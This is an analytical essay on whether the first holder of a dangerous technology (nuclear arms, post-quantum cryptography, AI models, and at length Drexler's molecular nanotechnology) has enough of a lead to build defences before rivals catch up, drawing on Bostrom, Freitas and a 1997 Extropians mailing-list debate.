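# Whether the first side to obtain a transformative technology has time to build defences against it

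## The question and the quantities that decide it

Whoever first obtains a powerful and dangerous technology has it alone for a while, and can use that time to build defences against attacks by rivals who later catch up. Whether the time is long enough depends on how soon rivals obtain the technology and how long a working defence takes to build. The problem comes up with nuclear weapons, engineered germs, code-breaking and artificial intelligence. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler raised it in 1986 about molecular nanotechnology, a proposed kind of manufacturing in which machines place molecules with atomic precision. The problem seemed especially acute there because a shield against the resulting weapons looked far harder to design than the weapons.

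In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom judged that bacteria-sized robots that copy themselves out of organic matter would be considerably easier to develop than a worldwide defence against them. He therefore expected a "period of vulnerability" during which the technology would have to be kept out of the wrong hands. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, describes a similar period as time that can be used to prepare. Her "adaptation buffer" runs from when people can see that AI will soon make some attack possible to when the ability is cheap enough for terrorists to have it. Whether there is time to build defences depends on which of these two periods is longer.

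The *first mover* is the state, company or group that first has the technology in usable form. Its *lead* is the time between when it obtains a usable means of attack and when the first hostile rival does. The *defensive window* is the same period, considered as time for building defences. The *defence time* runs from the day the first mover obtains the technology until an effective defence is in place where people need it, and it includes design, production and deployment. The *exposed period* is any time during which the rival can attack but the defence is not yet in place.

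The window is long enough when the defence time is shorter than the lead. Otherwise the exposed period equals the defence time minus the lead.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that a first mover has a lead of 4 years and needs 6 years to build its defence (2 for design, 1 for production and 3 for deployment). Assume also that the technology can be used as a weapon on the day the first mover gets it, so that the lead and the work on the defence start at the same time. The rival gets the technology after 4 years and the defence is ready after 6, so the first mover is exposed for 2 years.

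Design-ahead means designing weapons or defences before the tools to build them exist. If the first mover's engineers finish the 2 years of design beforehand, the defence takes only the 4 years needed for production and deployment, and is ready just as the rival gets its weapon. But if the rival steals the weapon's design early on, it has a weapon after 1 year instead of 4.

| Invented case | Lead | Defence time | Exposed period |
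|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 4 years | 6 years | 2 years |
| Two years of design-ahead | 4 years | 4 years | none |
| Theft, no preparation | 1 year | 6 years | 5 years |
| Theft, two years of design-ahead | 1 year | 4 years | 3 years |

Each year that theft takes off the lead adds a year of exposure, and in this example design-ahead can recover at most the two years that design would have taken. Rivals can also design ahead, and one with finished weapon plans needs only the tools. A thief who gets the plans of the shield may be able to design a weapon that goes around it, a risk the table leaves out.

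In practice nobody knows these numbers in advance, least of all the length of the lead, so Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats both times as random. The paper considers an AI developer that gives a model to chosen defenders before releasing it to the public. The head start works only if the defenders finish deploying their protection before the public release and before an adversary gets an equivalent model some other way. If we ignore the release date and assume that the defenders and the adversary each have a constant chance of succeeding per unit of time, the probability that the defenders finish first is μ/(μ + λ), where μ is the rate at which defenders finish and λ is the rate at which adversaries succeed. In one of Commey's illustrations, the defenders need two years on average and the adversary needs three months. A one-year head start then works with a probability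 of about 0.11, and an unlimited head start would raise that only slightly, to 1/9.

If the invented figures above are read as averages, the unprepared first mover has a 40 per cent chance of finishing in time, which falls to 14 per cent after the theft. The formula is crude for work that passes through several stages in turn, but it shows that luck can change the outcome whether or not the first mover meets the condition.

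An exposed period also does not have to end in an attack. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly compares the time between consequential AI advances with the time needed to respond to each. It warns that existing safeguards may be adequate even when the response is slower than the change, because restrictions already in force may cover the new behaviour. With weapons, fear of retaliation may also deter a rival from attacking throughout the exposed period.

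The replacement of today's encryption suggests that three years is a short time for deployment, even though it is longer than the two years allowed for design. A large enough quantum computer would break much of the public-key cryptography that now protects messages and software updates. Nobody has built one, but the United States has already started preparing. The first three replacement standards came out in August 2024, after what NIST (2024), the American standards agency, describes as an eight-year effort. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) estimates that it usually takes another 10 to 20 years to get from a standard to full integration, because companies have to build the algorithms into products, and customers have to buy those products and install them in their existing systems. The two stages together would take 18 to 28 years,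 and deployment would account for more than half of that time.

The new encryption methods run on ordinary computers, so here defenders can deploy them in advance as well as design them, which the first mover in the example could not do. But attackers can also start early, by copying encrypted data now and keeping it until a quantum computer can decrypt it. A secret that must last fifteen years therefore needs the new encryption fifteen years before such a computer exists. For this reason, Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, urged switching systems that need long-term confidentiality even sooner than the rest.

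### What "harder" can mean

Defence may be harder than attack in at least four ways. It may be more complex to design, cost more per unit of attack stopped, need wider deployment, or have to fail less often. Formal models of attack and defence are used to study whether attack is easier in general, but the timing question depends more on which part of the total time to build a defence each difficulty lengthens.

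Bostrom's comparison of a single destructive robot with a worldwide immune system is mostly about complexity. The attacker has to find only one thing that works, while the shield's designer has to deal with whatever an attacker might try. The shield therefore takes longer to design, so design-ahead helps more with this difficulty than with any other.

A longer lead lets the defender stockpile but does not change the *cost-exchange ratio*, which is what the defender must spend to offset each unit of the attacker's spending. If an interceptor costs three times as much as the missile it stops (invented figures again), the ratio is three, and a rival with half the defender's budget can build more missiles than the defender can stop. Commey points to the war in Ukraine, where cheap drones at first helped the weaker side but, once both sides had them, began to force whoever was defending to buy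 expensive countermeasures.

Breadth also matters, because an attacker chooses where to strike and the defender may have to cover everything. A remedy may exist long before it protects anyone. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) says that, unless people can be widely vaccinated before an attack with an engineered disease, the defenders must detect the attack, characterise the agent, develop and test a remedy, then make, distribute and administer perhaps billions of doses, all before the disease takes root. Software has a milder version of this problem. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang observe that critical infrastructure can go unpatched for years or even decades, because the system cannot stop running, the software's maker has gone out of business, or another component works only with the old version.

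Reliability matters most when a single successful attack would be a catastrophe. A shield that stops 99 attacks in 100 has about a 90 per cent chance of stopping ten independent attacks in a row, and a 37 per cent chance of stopping a hundred. Making the shield more reliable requires testing, and realistic tests may be impossible before an attack comes.

These difficulties can occur separately. The new encryption standards already exist, so the remaining difficulty is mostly getting them widely adopted. A missile defence might cover a whole country and still let too many missiles through.

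### Whom the defence protects

How often a defence may fail depends on what it protects, so an interception rate good enough for missile forces could be hopeless for cities. President Richard Nixon explained this difference in the White House's *Press Conference No. 4* (14 March 1969), when he replaced Sentinel, a plan that included missile defences for some American cities, with Safeguard, which would begin at two bases of the Minuteman nuclear missile. He said a city defence had to be "perfect or near perfect", and that even on the most optimistic projections a heavy one would leave 30 to 40 million Americans dead. That was less than half the toll without it. A defence of the missiles needed only to save enough of them for a retaliation that would make the enemy "think twice" about striking first.

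Protecting everyone is a larger job still, because neither a germ nor a *replicator*, a machine that can build copies of itself from material around it, would stop at the first mover's border. Drexler's remedy for replicators is the *active shield*, an automated defence that finds and destroys them as an immune system does with germs. It would have to work in countries that distrust whoever built it, and those countries also start preparing later. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) says that the success of society's own measures against dangerous AI capabilities depends on the time between a developer telling governments about the capabilities and their spread to malicious or irresponsible actors. If the first mover keeps quiet for half of its lead, everyone else has only the remaining half to prepare.

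The time needed to build defences against a technology depends on who is being defended. A first mover might secure its own forces in two years and its cities in ten, and never secure the rest of the world. Any claim that there was, or will be, enough time should therefore specify for whom.

### Losing a window that was long enough

Even if the lead appears long enough to build defences, the first mover may spend it on something else, its work may be disrupted, or people may not use the defences it builds.

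The first mover may prefer to build weapons, because the people and factories that could make defences can usually make more weapons instead, and weapons seem likely to bring results sooner. The temptation is greatest when the lead seems to offer a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough power to dominate all rivals. A government that expects to dominate everyone, or trusts the threat of retaliation to keep it safe, can let its lead run out before it builds defences, without ever deciding against them.

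A first mover may lose its window for building defences because rivals, afraid of what will happen when the window ends, refuse to wait. A *preventive attack* is one made to stop a rival from gaining or completing a capability. A defence can provoke one as readily as a weapon can, because a state with a good defence could strike first and be protected from the reply. Nixon gave this as one reason for rejecting a massive city defence. It would make an American first strike more credible to the Soviet Union, and he did not want to spoil the prospect of arms talks. *Superintelligence Strategy* applies the same logic to AI, predicting that rivals would respond to one state's bid for sole dominance with sabotage. Bostrom reports a related argument about nanotechnology, that two roughly equal powers would each have a dominant incentive to strike first in a crisis.

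The technology may also leak. Commey lists the routes by which an adversary can get the equivalent of a restricted AI model: developing one, stealing one, training a copy on the original's outputs, buying access through intermediaries, or waiting for a foreign or competing release. In his model the rates of independent routes add up, so three routes that would each take four years on average give an expected lead of only sixteen months. A first mover that considers only how soon a rival could reinvent the technology will therefore overestimate its time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that a developer can also spread a model's abilities deliberately, since publishing its parameters, the numbers that make up the trained system, spreads them immediately and permanently. Even without a leak, the technology gets cheaper. Toner says that a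 task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later.

Finally, people may not adopt a defence that exists, and officials can miss this failure if they check only whether the defence exists. American federal agencies have had the new encryption standards since August 2024. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) gives the deadlines for the change. The most sensitive systems must replace their methods for agreeing on secret keys by the end of 2030 and their digital signatures by the end of 2031, and the whole federal migration is due by 2035. Yet a 2025 audit by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that none of 24 agencies had fully done three preparatory jobs: listing the vulnerable cryptography, estimating the cost of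 the change, and testing the replacements, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. The agencies may have made progress since. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* finds governments similarly reluctant to invest in resilience against AI risks, partly because the federal government is slow to adapt and partly because rules for AI companies are easier to justify than measures across society.

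### Why these cases

The cases that follow differ in the length of the lead, the kind of defence needed and the outcome. The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for four years. Spies who find a secret way into a cipher may keep that advantage for much longer, while an AI company may be only months ahead of the models that anyone can download. Defending against radar-jamming foil required changes to one's own radar, missile defence required machines that hit warheads in flight, and DNA screening required the cooperation of the firms that sell synthetic DNA. Some defences were put in place, some never were, and some protected much less than their builders first intended. The worst attacks involving nanotechnology, mirror bacteria (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules) or superintelligent AI are still hypothetical, so the evidence in those cases consists of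 arguments and forecasts.

A set of cases like this can show how windows get lost and which part of the defence time tends to be longer than expected, but not how often a first mover succeeds. There are too few cases, and they are not a random sample. They are the ones that left records, and a secret lead that ended quietly with a good defence may have left none. The worst failures would be missing too. Bostrom points out that people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had escaped destruction, so humanity's survival so far is poor evidence that it was ever safe.

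## Drexler's plan for shields against nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology would make things by holding reactive molecules in chosen positions until they bond. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described its basic tool, the *assembler*, as a programmable machine, too small to see, with an arm that puts molecules in place. An assembler that can build almost anything can build another assembler, which makes it a replicator. If it can also use what it finds outdoors as material and fuel, a single one could multiply into an arsenal. Drexler warned that tough, omnivorous replicators could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. This prospect soon became known as "gray goo".

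Drexler (2006) later withdrew part of this account in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the book's anniversary edition, where he wrote that manufacturing does not need tiny self-replicating machines. Desktop factories would be simpler and more efficient, and a 10-kilogram one could make 10 kilograms of products in a few hours. He had made the same argument in a paper two years earlier, though *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) quotes him as still calling runaway replicators theoretically possible. If industry never needs replicators, an accident with one becomes much less likely, but somebody could still build one on purpose.

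### What exists in 2026

Nobody has built an assembler. Some of the closest work comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa whose papers list two veteran theorists of the field, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, among their many authors. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) introduced the company's method in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*. The method inverts the usual microscope arrangement, so that tall molecules standing on a surface act as the tools and a flat silicon chip above them is the workpiece. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used it to lay down carbon two atoms at a time, at four degrees above absolute zero, in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. They drew an X out of 18 atoms and added a second pair of atoms to a pair already in place.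 Each kind of step worked between 84 and 97 per cent of the time. If each step works 93 per cent of the time, ten steps in a row will all succeed slightly less than half the time.

For comparison, Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, estimated that the simplest self-copying assembler would need about 70 million atoms. ("Ecophagy" is his word for the eating of the living environment.)

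Researchers are slowly automating the placement of single atoms and molecules. In September 2026 AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* reported that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States had trained an AI system to move single molecules. According to Techno-Science's *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule*, the system arranged 37 carbon monoxide molecules on copper in about 900 operations over more than 25 hours, and a human sometimes had to repair the microscope's tip. Each move took about a minute. At one atom a minute, placing 70 million atoms would take 133 years. Folding strands of DNA into designed shapes produces much larger objects, but Dam (2026), in *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics*, lists stability, scale and manufacturing among the method's unsolved problems.

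For now, then, design-ahead is the only kind of defensive work that anyone could do.

### The plan of 1986

Drexler set out his plan mainly in the book's eleventh chapter, "Engines of Destruction". The plan begins with a "leading force", his name for the first mover. He hoped this force would be cautious enough to use its lead to prepare for others to catch up.

Drexler's plan begins with containing the early replicators, which can sit behind several walls or in laboratories in space. Holding them should not be hard, since nobody will have designed them to escape. Engineers can also make them unfit for life outside. A replicator might carry a counter that stops it after a fixed number of copies, or need a synthetic "vitamin" that does not occur in nature.

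Containment withholds the benefits of assemblers as well as the dangers, so the leading force would next develop limited assemblers. These could make useful products but not unrestricted assemblers or weapons, so ordinary people could have them. The leading force would destroy the records of how it made its first assembler to stop anyone from working back from the limited kind to the unrestricted kind. That protects against people who start from the leading force's products, but does little against a rival whose own chemists are already working towards an assembler.

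Drexler still wanted outsiders to do research, so he proposed a sealed laboratory, perhaps the size of a thumb, that would plug into a computer and have a microscopic workspace inside. Information could pass in and out but matter could not, and the laboratory would destroy its contents if anyone tried to open it. Researchers could then build dangerous devices and watch them work without being able to remove them.

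Active shields, the last step in Drexler's plan, depend on testing inside sealed laboratories. Some designers would invent threats, others would invent defences, and they would test the two against each other. The defenders would learn what to fix from each threat that got through. Shields that held up could then be deployed outside the laboratory.

Drexler conceded that this last step would come late. He wrote that dangerous replicators will be far simpler to design than systems that can stop them, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. A time of danger therefore seemed unavoidable, and most of the plan is meant to get through it. Bostrom described this "period of vulnerability" in 2002 and explained why the technology would be hard to police in the meantime. Nuclear weapons need rare isotopes or large plants that inspectors can find, but replicators need neither. Bostrom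 also thought that precautions much like Drexler's could make accidents very unlikely, which left deliberate misuse as the bigger worry.

Drexler still had three reasons to hope that shields could work. Immune systems succeed even though the pathogens they fight are simpler and breed faster. Defenders fight on home ground, where they can prepare positions and supplies in advance. And engineering might become much faster, since he expected machines to take over the design work. If they worked a million times as fast as people, they would do a million years of engineering in one year.

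### What a millionfold speed-up would leave undone

The third reason matters most because it is the only one that would close the gap in design. It also looks like the weakest part of the plan when one counts the whole defence time.

Design and some of the testing could become much faster. If replicators copy themselves every 100 seconds, a contest in a sealed laboratory can run through about 315,000 generations in a year, and many laboratories can run contests at once.

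Simulation is less dependable than the plan requires. The American National Research Council reviewed Drexler's technical work in 2006 and, as Drexler reports, found that properties such as error rates and speed could be calculated in theory "but not predicted with confidence". *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. The researchers pressed a molecular tool against silicon and pulled it away, to see whether it would leave its two carbon atoms behind. The two bonds competing to hold the carbon had calculated strengths within 1 per cent of each other, too close to predict the outcome. In 197 trials, the carbon stayed on the silicon 107 times. The researchers then reasoned that a tool with a carbon atom in place of its one germanium atom would pull silicon atoms out instead. They needed the microscope to confirm this, and the new tool, which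 also had shorter legs, pulled silicon out in all 163 trials.

Field tests would be even slower. A shield spread through soil and air has to distinguish replicators from bacteria, spores and dust, and must not harm insects and birds that pass through it. Testing whether it damages a crop would require waiting for the crop to grow.

Factories that make their own weight in products within hours could produce shields quickly. Getting permission to install them abroad could take longer, because foreign governments would have trouble checking what else the shields could do.

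Suppose, with invented figures, that a shield would take 100 years at today's pace, with 95 for design and laboratory work and 5 for field trials and deployment. If the design and laboratory work went a million times faster, it would take 50 minutes, but the shield would still take five years. A hundredfold speed-up would already bring the total to just under six years, so going from a hundredfold to a millionfold saves less than a year. Fast engineering also helps whoever designs the weapons, if they have it too. Drexler's third reason can therefore remove the design gap, but it is little help in judging whether the defence time is shorter than the lead.

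### The 1997 argument about immune systems

Members of the Extropians list, an email forum for enthusiasts of radical future technology, harshly criticised Drexler's first reason in August and September 1997. Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, asked whether anyone knew of work on the feasibility of active shields. The resulting thread, titled "Goo prophylaxis", ran for a little over two weeks.

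Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, replied that immune systems do fairly well against natural "goo", though they use a noticeable amount of energy. He thought shields were feasible but unlikely to be perfect. Bostrom (1997) agreed that biology gave some hope, but had two doubts. The first was that an enemy would design his replicators, rather than rely on evolution as natural parasites do, though Bostrom added that the defence would be designed too, which might offset the enemy's advantage. The second was that replicators might use chemical reactions that no organism has ever had to survive. In a later message, Bostrom insisted that accidents were the easy part, since a shield had to protect people from "a Saddam Hussein with nanotech".

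Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997), later known for his warnings about AI, criticized the analogy between such shields and the immune system. He argued that the human immune system is vastly more sophisticated than a virus, yet people still catch colds, and that viruses leave most of their hosts alive only because killing them is bad strategy. He also argued that an attacker as sophisticated as the defence would win at once, because "it is easier to destroy than create", and that an average educated person could eventually break any immune system that a human could design. Bostrom called this a very good point.

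Sandberg (1997) wanted numbers. Yudkowsky had suggested that nanomachines could build a nuclear bomb, so Sandberg worked out how much ordinary rock they would have to process to collect 10 kilograms of uranium-235. He got about 7,000 tonnes. His own inputs actually give nearly 700,000, so the slip understated his case. He also sketched a shield for others to break:

- an inert skin, perhaps of diamond, with sensors that notice a breach;
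- sealed compartments, so that an infection in one can be cut off and destroyed;
- patrolling devices that check the surface markings of everything they meet against a secret list, and sometimes take a unit apart to look inside;
- other devices that watch for unusual activity;
- factories deep inside that make the patrols, which therefore never need to copy themselves.

About a week later, Bostrom objected that an enemy could destroy the shield without getting inside it, by using replicators outside to make huge quantities of explosive.

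Hal Finney, a programmer, thought Yudkowsky had misdescribed viruses. Finney (1997) pointed out that a virus mainly makes more viruses, and that the damage is largely a side effect. A single gray goo machine does little harm until it multiplies, and the machinery it uses to multiply is as open to attack as anything it consumes. He expected shifting "war zones" between fairly stable regions. Bostrom answered that someone could design machines purely to destroy. Damien Sullivan, writing as The Low Golden Willow (1997), replied that there would not be very many such machines.

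Freitas later showed how an attacker could get round Sullivan's objection. The machines would multiply quietly until there were enough of them, then stop copying and start destroying. While they multiply, Finney is right and the defender has several advantages. It can have its own machines ready in advance, and those machines can concentrate on attack, while the replicators have to copy themselves and hide or fight at the same time. Grant (1997), another contributor to the thread, had similarly argued that goo has to carry its own factory, while a mass-produced goo-killer does not. Freitas added that wrecking a complex machine takes fewer resources than building one, so Yudkowsky's slogan also applies to the defence. But Freitas thought that once the copying stops, only the advantage of preparation remains fully effective.

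Members of the list also disagreed about how much of the world a shield must cover. In *Goo prophylaxis*, Bostrom (1997) proposed as a point of consensus that an immune system had to be global to work. Sandberg disagreed, and Sullivan asked whether there was a global biological immune system against flesh-eating bacteria. Yudkowsky said that a personal shield could deal with a few stray "spores" of goo but not with a sea of it. Bostrom then put the necessary coverage at 99.99 per cent of the Earth or more. The remaining 0.01 per cent is about 51,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Costa Rica, so one small country that refused the shield could undo it.

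Carl Feynman, an engineer, doubted that the defenders would be caught unprepared. In *Goo prophylaxis*, Feynman (1997) expected the technology to advance from protein-like materials to diamond-like ones through several stages, each needing thousands of "genius-years" of work. By the time anyone had diamond-like weapons, the world would have spent years fighting weaker ones. If he is right, defenders would learn from those earlier weapons. A millionfold speed-up in engineering would weaken this argument considerably, because thousands of years of work would then take hours.

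The analogy with immune systems supports fairly modest conclusions. Immune systems show that a complex defender can coexist with simple, fast-breeding attackers, and that a species can survive with a defence that often fails. But a shield against a weapon built to kill everyone cannot lose people at the rate that immune systems do.

### Doublings, heat and warning time

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil describes an attacker who first scatters replicators thinly through the living world and then sets them all multiplying. If their number doubles every 100 seconds, fifty doublings take 83 minutes and multiply it by about a thousand trillion. Kurzweil uses this arithmetic to estimate that the second stage would take about 90 minutes, which is too little time for anyone to design a defence.

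The 100-second copying time comes from Freitas. Two arms, each placing a million atoms a second, would need at least 35 seconds to place 70 million atoms, and he judged 100 seconds to be a reasonable minimum for copying the whole machine. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes to copy themselves. Starting from one replicator, the population would use up the carbon in all living things after about 110 doublings. Freitas's formula for continuous growth gives about two hours for this, ignoring travel time. Replicators drifting on the wind from a single release point would need about a month to get round the world, but a million release points would cut this to 40 minutes.

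His main objection to such speeds is heat. With the methods now foreseeable, building a kilogram of replicators would give off about 100 megajoules. Replicators that converted the biosphere in hours would burn their own food, so they would have to slow down long before that. If they kept the Earth's average temperature to 27°C, heat would begin to limit them when they had converted only 0.001 per cent of living matter, and the last 17 doublings would take about seven months. If they kept the warming to about 4°C, near the limit of what climate measurements could immediately detect, they would need about 20 months.

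Freitas went through several other cases as well, including replicators that live in the air or on bare rock.

| Freitas's case | Time needed | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded everywhere, heat ignored | about 2 hours | heat, almost at once |
| Warming held to about 4°C | about 20 months | climate measurements |
| Solar-powered dust in the air | 2 days to block out the sun | about 3.5 hours from 1% dimming |
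| Rock-eating replicators on land | about 2.6 years to equal the mass of living things | soil sampling |

The dust is the hardest threat to defend against. Freitas proposed tiny robots that would unfold a net around the whole planet and let it sink through the air. This would take 88 kilograms of robots at each of a million launch sites, about one per town, and the basic version would need a day to sweep the atmosphere once. With 3.5 hours' warning, the dust would darken the sky before the first sweep ended. It would then grow much more slowly for lack of light, and Freitas expected the defenders to catch up. Better monitors might detect the dust at a hundred-millionth of full density, which by his growth formula would give about 14 hours' warning, but the robots would still have to be in place beforehand.

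The heat argument is vulnerable because it depends on wasteful chemistry. Drexler thought that dissipation might in theory fall a thousandfold, to 0.1 megajoules per kilogram. Freitas calculated that replicators that efficient could finish their last doubling in about 1,000 seconds without boiling the environment, though he knew of no design that would do it.

The second is that an attacker does not need to convert the biosphere to kill everyone. In one of his examples, machines making up 0.06 per cent of a person's weight, about 42 grams, kill that person in one second. Enough for eight billion people would weigh some 340,000 tonnes. In the seven-month case above, heat starts to slow the replicators at 50 million tonnes, so an attacker could build enough to kill everyone with less than 1 per cent of that amount. Making them over a month would release about 13 gigawatts of heat on average,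 roughly a thousandth of the power people already use. An attacker who took an hour to kill people instead of a second would need a sixtieth as much machinery. Thermometers would not detect such a stockpile if its makers spread it out well.

Direct inspection might work. Freitas estimated that visiting every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year would take 10²¹ monitoring robots, with a total volume of only 1,000 cubic metres and a power demand of around 10 gigawatts. For a mature nanotechnology, these are few resources. But the robots would be deployed worldwide inside every living body, which again raises the problem of consent.

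### What each side needs to be true

The pessimists are right only if someone can build a replicator that survives outdoors, and can do so before shields are in place. Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology thought this would be very hard. In Responsible Nanotechnology's *Worse Than Gray Goo* (2004), he listed what the replicator must fit into a tiny space: a metabolism, a fabricator, a computer holding the full blueprints, and a shell that can deal with the environment. This difficulty is only partly reassuring, because Phoenix expected faster and more controllable nano-weapons to arrive first, and a shield against goo may not stop those. The pessimists also need the attacker to reach dangerous numbers unnoticed. Kurzweil's 90 minutes starts only after the replicators are everywhere, and someone could catch them while they are spreading.

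Freitas's defence depends on replicators being inefficient or attackers growing them in ways that are easy to detect. Above all, the monitors must be running and the defensive robots in stock before the first attack. He also assumed that the defenders' nanotechnology was as good as the attacker's. He recommended starting early, with a moratorium on free-living artificial replicators, infrared satellites to watch for hot spots, and a long research programme on countermeasures. His calculations make a good case that a finished shield could work against many replicators, but they don't show that it could be built any sooner. They are therefore compatible with Drexler's time of danger, the length of which would depend on how soon a rival could build the weapon.

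## How long a lead in nanotechnology would last

A shield that takes years to test and install helps only if the first mover stays ahead that long. On the Extropians list in August 1997, Bostrom thought the first mover might never lose its lead. He wrote that Finney's forecast of shifting war zones presupposed that "the first nanopower won't obtain world dominion", which he found very dubious. Grant replied that someone could have written the same sentence about nuclear weapons in 1937 or gunpowder in 1337. He thought a balance of power soon forms whenever several groups can develop a new technology, though he allowed that one group might now be strong enough to prevent competing research. Yudkowsky rejected the comparison because, he argued, nanotechnology could subdue an enemy within days, whereas gunpowder could not and the holders of nuclear weapons had chosen not to.

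If Yudkowsky was right, the first side to obtain nanotechnology would need a far longer lead to build defences against it than to conquer its rivals. With a one-year lead, it might have far too little time to test those defences, even if it had ample time to win a war.

### Bostrom's case for a lasting lead

Bostrom expected a head start to grow, because each partial success would help the leader reach the next one. Sullivan objected that the trailing laboratories could pool more brainpower than the leader had. Bostrom answered that the leading laboratory could collaborate too, and would be the more attractive partner.

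They also disagreed about secrecy. Feynman argued that a leader could pay for the next generation of machines only by selling products or making threats. Either would show that there was power to be had, and everyone would then "work like crazy to catch up". Bostrom replied that a leader could sell things without showing how it made them, or secretly use better computers for military work. He later gave the example of medicines that chemists can already make, but only at great cost. Rivals who saw such products would learn roughly what works, but would still have to find out how to do it.

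Secrecy of this kind probably gains less time than Bostrom hoped, because a rival government's hardest decision may be whether to fund the work at all. Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter from a 1991 book that Drexler wrote with Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, includes a fictional scenario in which Japan builds the first assembler and keeps its methods secret. The secrecy "scarcely delays" the spread of the technology, because the demonstration persuades other countries to fund the same work. A European laboratory soon succeeds by a somewhat different method and the Americans follow a year later, so Japan loses its lead even though its methods stay secret.

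However, Bostrom's argument can hold even if the lead is short. He thought that some successive generations of the technology could differ enormously in military strength. In that case, the first power to reach the later generation would easily beat a rival only one generation behind.

### F1, in symbols and in words

On 31 August Bostrom wrote out his understanding of Feynman's claim, which he called F1. He described progress as a sequence of discoveries, N0, N1, N2 and so on, that included certain milestones, which he listed "in no particular order". One was the first "red goo", a replicator weapon that could extinguish all intelligent life if no immune system stopped it. Others were later generations of that weapon, a global immune system against each generation, and a good defence against nuclear, biological, chemical and conventional arms.

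Let L be the point the leader has reached and C the point its competitors have reached. Let Wᵢ be the discovery that makes weapon generation i possible, Sᵢ the one that makes a shield against it possible, and A the one that gives a defence against older arms. F1 then reads:

For every i, if L ≥ Wᵢ and L ≥ A, then either C ≥ Sᵢ, or there is some j for which C ≥ Wⱼ and L < Sⱼ.

This means that, however large the early lead was, by the time the leader can build a given weapon and withstand older ones, its competitors have either a shield against that weapon or a weapon the leader cannot stop. The "if" and "then" are a reconstruction, because the symbol that joined the two halves, probably an arrow, is missing from the online archive. This reading fits the rest of the message.

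Some invented numbers show how much F1 requires. Suppose the first weapon comes at discovery 50, the defence against older arms at 55, the shield against the first weapon at 70 and the second weapon at 80.

| Leader has reached | Rival has reached | What the rival has | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 45 | no weapon and no shield | fails |
| 55 | 52 | a weapon the leader cannot stop | holds |
| 70 | 67 | a weapon the leader can stop, and no shield | fails |
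| 73 | 70 | its own shield | holds |

A rival ten discoveries behind is defenceless as soon as the leader can attack. If the rival is only three behind, it is safe at first because it can retaliate in kind. It becomes defenceless when the leader finishes its shield, and stays that way until it finishes its own shield. For F1 to hold throughout, the rival would need to have the second weapon by the time the leader finishes its shield, and new weapons would have to keep arriving before the shields against old ones.

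Bostrom gave two reasons for doubting F1. First, a leader that had used design-ahead to build up a stock of finished designs could build many of them at once when the right tools arrived. Second, design cycles would get shorter, at the latest when machine intelligence began to develop, so the same lead in time would mean a larger gap in technology. A rival one year behind is two generations behind if each generation takes six months, and twelve behind if each takes one month.

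Both reasons are sound but limited, and the advantages they describe help an attacker more than a defender. Rivals can prepare designs too, and would advance just as suddenly once they had their own tools. Shorter cycles let the leader design more kinds of shield during its one-year lead, but they don't extend that lead and do little to speed up field trials or installation abroad.

### Feynman's ladder of materials

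Feynman expected nanotechnology to advance gradually, because engineers need a fairly stiff assembler to make a stiffer one. A machine made of stiffer material can place molecules more precisely and assemble more tightly bonded materials, which are themselves stiffer. He imagined engineers starting with protein, which is chemically similar to nylon and about as strong, and passing through materials like Kevlar, quartz and sapphire before reaching diamond. He agreed that an army or an immune system would be like a bear fighting a helicopter gunship if somebody jumped from present technology to diamond-like machines in a very short time, but he thought the usual story was wrong to assume such a jump.

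Each step in developing nanotechnology would be valuable in itself, but nobody would get from the first to the last "alone and in secret". A first mover would therefore have a series of short leads, and defenders could build their defences in stages, with each stage needing to stop only the weapons that existed at the time.

Feynman based his estimate of thousands of genius-years per step on the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which he took as the smallest thing able to reproduce itself. Its design holds about a million bits of information, which he thought was roughly as much as a car or a medium-sized program. The first program of that size that he knew of, IBM's OS/360 of 1964, had taken 5,000 person-years. Bostrom objected that bacteria, cars and commercial software all have to be fairly efficient, while a first replicator only has to work. He pointed to the Game of Life, a simulation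 in which simple rules switch the squares of a grid on and off. People had designed a general-purpose computer inside it by combining identical parts into larger parts. The computer was very big, but designing it took far less than a thousand genius-years.

Feynman had mocked Bostrom's earlier suggestion that the design work was fairly manageable. He wrote that Drexler and Merkle, "two very (very!) smart guys", had worked for years and produced designs for some bearings, a transmission and a few other parts. At that rate, he estimated, a complete assembler would take about a millennium. Nobody has built one in the 29 years since, which fits Feynman's expectations better than Bostrom's.

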